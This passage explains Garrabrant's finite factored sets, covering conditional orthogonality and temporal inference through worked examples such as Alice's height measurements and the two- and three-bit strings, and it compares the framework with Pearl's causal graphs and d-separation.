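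In a simplified version of the example, Alice is either 180 or 190 cm tall, each of the two measurements is off by plus or minus 1 cm, and all eight combinations of height and errors are equally likely. Both readings are 181 cm only if Alice is 180 cm tall and both errors are +1 cm.

| | Bob reads 181 | Charlie reads 181 | Both read 181 | Needed for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height unknown | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
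| Height is 180 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The match in the bottom row holds even if the errors are not evenly balanced. If Bob's error is +1 with probability β and Charlie's with probability γ, then given a height of 180, both read 181 with probability βγ.

Knowing Alice's height only partially would not make Bob's and Charlie's measurements orthogonal. If Alice could also be 170 cm tall, and we learned only that she was at least 180 cm, her height would still vary within E, so Height would stay in both conditional histories. Even knowing her exact height would not be enough if Bob and Charlie used the same stretched tape measure, because the amount of stretch would be another factor in both histories.

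Garrabrant gives a similar example in the Game of Life. He picks two later cells, each determined by a square of starting cells, where the two squares overlap in just two cells. The later cells are not orthogonal, but they become orthogonal given the states of the two shared starting cells.

### Why the readings can't be factors

The height and the two readings can't serve as the factors, even though they are the quantities people would write down. In the version with eight worlds, each reading has four possible values (179, 181, 189 and 191), so the three partitions allow 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations of answers. Most of these combinations fit no world. For example, Bob cannot read 191 if Alice is 180 cm tall.

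If the errors could be any real numbers, every combination of height and readings would fit exactly one world, so the height and the readings would form a factorization. They would still be the wrong factors for this story, because Bob's reading would be orthogonal to Alice's height, and so independent of it in every product distribution. That would be strange for a measurement of her height.

Filan adds in a footnote that one can list each world by its height and two readings, as long as the factors are the height and each reading's difference from it. This gives the same results, because only the labels of the worlds have changed.

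### Common causes and common effects

In Pearl's terms, Alice's height is a common cause of the two readings, so conditioning on it makes them orthogonal. The sum in Filan's first example is a common effect of the three coordinates, so conditioning on it makes them related.

| | Height and readings | Coordinates and sum |
|---|---|---|
| Role of what one learns | common cause | common effect |
| Histories before | both readings have Height | X1 and X2 share nothing |
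| Effect of conditioning | Height leaves both histories | the coordinates form one block |
| Result | the readings become orthogonal | X1 and X2 stop being orthogonal |

*Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* gives an example in which two variables have a noisy common effect. The factors are two bits, X and Y, and the roll of a die. A third variable, Z, is 1 if the bits differ and the roll isn't six, and 0 otherwise. If Z is 1, the bits must differ and the roll can't be six, so the bits form one block and the die another. If Z is 0, the bits can differ only if the roll was six, so all three factors form one block. In both cases the conditional histories of X and Y overlap.

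Kehrenberg also works through a chain, in which one variable influences a second and the second influences a third. Alice's story becomes a chain if Charlie copies Bob's reading into a notebook, sometimes incorrectly, instead of measuring her. Suppose she is either 180 or 182 cm tall. The note depends on her height, Bob's error and the copying error, so it is not orthogonal to her height. If Bob's reading is 181, either Alice is 180 cm tall and his error is +1, or she is 182 cm tall and his error is −1. Given that reading, her height and Bob's error form one block, but the note depends only on the copying error, so her height and the note are orthogonal.

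These agreements with Pearl extend to all of his graphs with finitely many variables and values. Garrabrant and colleagues build a factored set from any such graph by including, for each variable, one factor for every combination of values of its direct causes. Bob's reading, for instance, gets one factor for what he would read if Alice were 180 cm tall and another for what he would read if she were 190 cm. They prove that d-separation in the graph matches conditional orthogonality in the factored set, and that one variable is strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

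### One value or every value

Each case so far conditions on a single event, such as a height of 2 metres, but one can also condition on a whole variable. Garrabrant defines X and Y as orthogonal given a partition Z if they are orthogonal given every part of Z. Bob's and Charlie's readings are orthogonal given Height, because the same argument applies whatever Alice's height is.

Two variables are orthogonal given a third only if they are orthogonal given each of its values, as the sum in Filan's first example shows. If x1 + x2 + x3 = 6, all three coordinates must be 2, since none can be larger. X1 and X2 are then constant, so their conditional histories are empty and they are trivially orthogonal. The same happens if the sum is −6. But X1 and X2 are not orthogonal given a sum of 1, so they are not orthogonal given the sum as a variable. In the version with two decimal places, the sum has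 1,201 possible values, and X1 and X2 are orthogonal given only 6 and −6.

A partition can have a different conditional history for each value of Z, as X does in the example with the die, so there is no single "history of X given Z". The definition of conditional orthogonality compares the histories of X and Y separately for each value of Z.

### Working backwards from data

Alice's height is before both Bob's reading and Charlie's, because the histories of both readings contain {Height}. Neither reading is before the other, because each depends on an error that the other does not.

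These conclusions follow directly from Filan's choice of factors. Kehrenberg likewise says that he built the order into his chain, so recovering it is only a consistency check. Someone who has only data doesn't know the factors. Garrabrant's method of temporal inference starts from facts about orthogonality, which the fundamental theorem connects to independence in the data, and works out what order they imply.

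Let Ω be the set of outcomes that an observer can tell apart. Garrabrant considers models of Ω rather than factorizations of Ω itself, because some of the underlying factors may be hidden. A model is a finite factored set together with a function f that assigns an outcome in Ω to each point of its base set S. If Alice is 180 or 182 cm tall and the observer sees only the two readings, f assigns the outcome "both read 181" to two different points of S. Any question about outcomes is also a question about points of S, so it has a history in the model.

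The observer's evidence is a list of statements that certain partitions are orthogonal, perhaps given a third, and a list of statements that certain partitions are not. If any model fits both lists, infinitely many do, since one can always add details to S that don't affect the value of f. The observer can infer that X is before Y only if this is true in every model that fits.

### The order of two bits

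Suppose that a machine prints two-bit strings with these frequencies:

| String | Frequency |
|---|---|
| 00 | 28% |
| 01 | 12% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 11 | 42% |

The partition First (the value of the first bit) is independent of Equal (whether the bits are equal), because the bits are equal in 70% of the strings whether they start with 0 or 1. Second (the value of the second bit) is not independent of Equal, because the bits are equal in about 61% of the strings that end in 0 and 78% of those that end in 1.

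Garrabrant proves that First is strictly before Second using only the facts that First is orthogonal to Equal and that Equal is not orthogonal to itself. A partition is orthogonal to itself only if its history is empty, so the second fact just means that Equal is not constant. The frequencies would supply other facts too, but those could not undo the conclusion.

Take any model that fits, and let H1, H2 and HE be the histories of First, Second and Equal in that model.

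1. Anyone who knows the second bit and whether the bits are equal can work out the first bit. So every factor in H1 is in H2 or HE.
2. First and Equal are orthogonal, so no factor in H1 is in HE. Therefore H1 ⊆ H2.
3. Anyone who knows both bits can tell whether they are equal, so every factor in HE is in H1 or H2. None is in H1, so HE ⊆ H2.
4. Equal is not constant, so HE contains at least one factor. That factor is in H2 but not in H1, so First is strictly before Second.

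(Readers who check this against Garrabrant's paper will find an intersection sign in the first step where the argument needs a union.)

At least one model fits, namely Ω itself with First and Equal as its factors. This is the earlier copy-or-reverse story, with a 70% chance of copying. Mayer's version of the result uses Pearl's kind of model. In that version, First must be an ancestor of Second in the graph, unless First and Equal are independent only by numerical coincidence.

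Pearl's method can't find an order if the two bits are its only variables. If the bits are dependent, either could influence the other, or something else could influence both. Garrabrant gets further because he also checks whether the first bit is independent of Equal. Pearl's method could use this independence too if somebody supplied Equal as a third variable. First and Equal would be independent of each other but both related to Second, which is the pattern of a common effect. The advantage of factored sets in this example is that nobody has to choose the right variables beforehand.

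Garrabrant also sees the result as a way to tell basic concepts from derived ones. He imagines a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the number and the colour chosen independently. One could also call the symbol "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. He borrows these words from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Colour, number, and grue-or-bleen are related in the same way as First, Equal and Second, so the same proof shows that colour comes before grue-or-bleen. This fits the intuition that colour is the more basic concept.

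The method can fail if an independence in the data is only a coincidence. If the machine's first bit were fair, the frequencies would be 35%, 15%, 15% and 35%, and Second would also be independent of Equal. Treating both independences as orthogonality would put each bit strictly before the other, so no model could fit. Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption, called faithfulness, which rules out independences that do not follow from the graph's structure. Garrabrant concedes that his theory has no reasonable way to handle four equally likely outcomes, for which First, Second and Equal are pairwise independent.

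### The order of three bits

Conditional orthogonality does not appear in the two-bit proof, but it is essential in Garrabrant's other example. Here Ω contains the eight strings of three bits, and Equal still asks whether the first two bits are equal. The evidence consists of six facts:

| Orthogonal | Not orthogonal |
|---|---|
| First and Equal | First and Third |
| First and Third, given Second | Equal and Third |
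| Equal and Third, given Second | Third and itself, given Second |

The last fact on the right means that the second bit does not always determine the third. From these facts, Garrabrant proves that First is strictly before Second and Second is strictly before Third. With H3 as the history of Third, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. First is strictly before Second by the two-bit argument. Second depends only on First and Equal, so H2 consists of H1 and HE together.
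2. Once the second bit is known, the first bit determines whether the first two are equal, and vice versa. Changing one without the other would change the second bit. So, given either value of Second, all the factors in H2 form one block.
3. The first bit can still vary when the second is known, so its conditional history is not empty and must be the whole block H2. Third is orthogonal to First given Second, so the conditional history of Third contains nothing from H2.
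4. Without conditioning, First and Third do share a factor. Changing that factor alone can therefore change the third bit in some situation. By step 3, this is possible only if the second bit changes too.
5. Now hold everything outside H2 as it is in that situation. The third bit then depends only on the second bit, and changes whenever the second bit does. Every factor in H2 can change the second bit, so every one can change the third. Therefore H2 ⊆ H3.
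6. The third bit still varies when the second is known, so it must also depend on some factor outside H2. Second is therefore strictly before Third.

In one model that fits, the machine copies or reverses the first bit to get the second, then copies or reverses the second to get the third. The base set of this model has eight points. Garrabrant uses a model with twelve points, in which the last factor has three settings: make the third bit 0, make it 1, or copy the second bit. The two models have different factors but give the same order, as the proof requires.

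With only the three bits as variables, Pearl's method would not determine their order. A chain from First to Third, a chain from Third to First, and a graph with Second as a common cause all imply the same independences. Adding Equal as a fourth variable creates a different problem because First and Equal together determine Second. Second is therefore constant given First and Equal, which makes it independent of Third. Third is also independent of First and Equal given Second. Under the rules of d-separation, these two facts would imply that Third is independent of the other three variables, which is false.

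Garrabrant and colleagues show the same conflict with a list of numbers, their average, and a noisy quantity that depends only on the average. They conclude that no graph's d-separations match all the independences in such a case. Conditional orthogonality doesn't satisfy the rule that causes the conflict, so it can represent all these independences.

### Is there a general procedure?

Garrabrant found both proofs by hand. His paper leaves open whether any algorithm could always determine whether a given order follows from an arbitrary list of facts about a finite Ω.

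A computer could search through models one at a time. If it finds a model that fits the facts but has a different order, then the order does not follow from the facts. Failing to find one proves nothing unless we know how large a model we need to check. Some limit must exist for each Ω, because models can differ in only finitely many ways that matter to the question, but Garrabrant did not know how to compute one.

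A computer could also search for proofs like the two above to confirm some orders, but he was unsure whether the search could be made efficient. Mayer later commented that he was writing up the decidability of temporal inference in the finite case and would probably work on efficiency next. None of the post titles on his profile page mentions either result.
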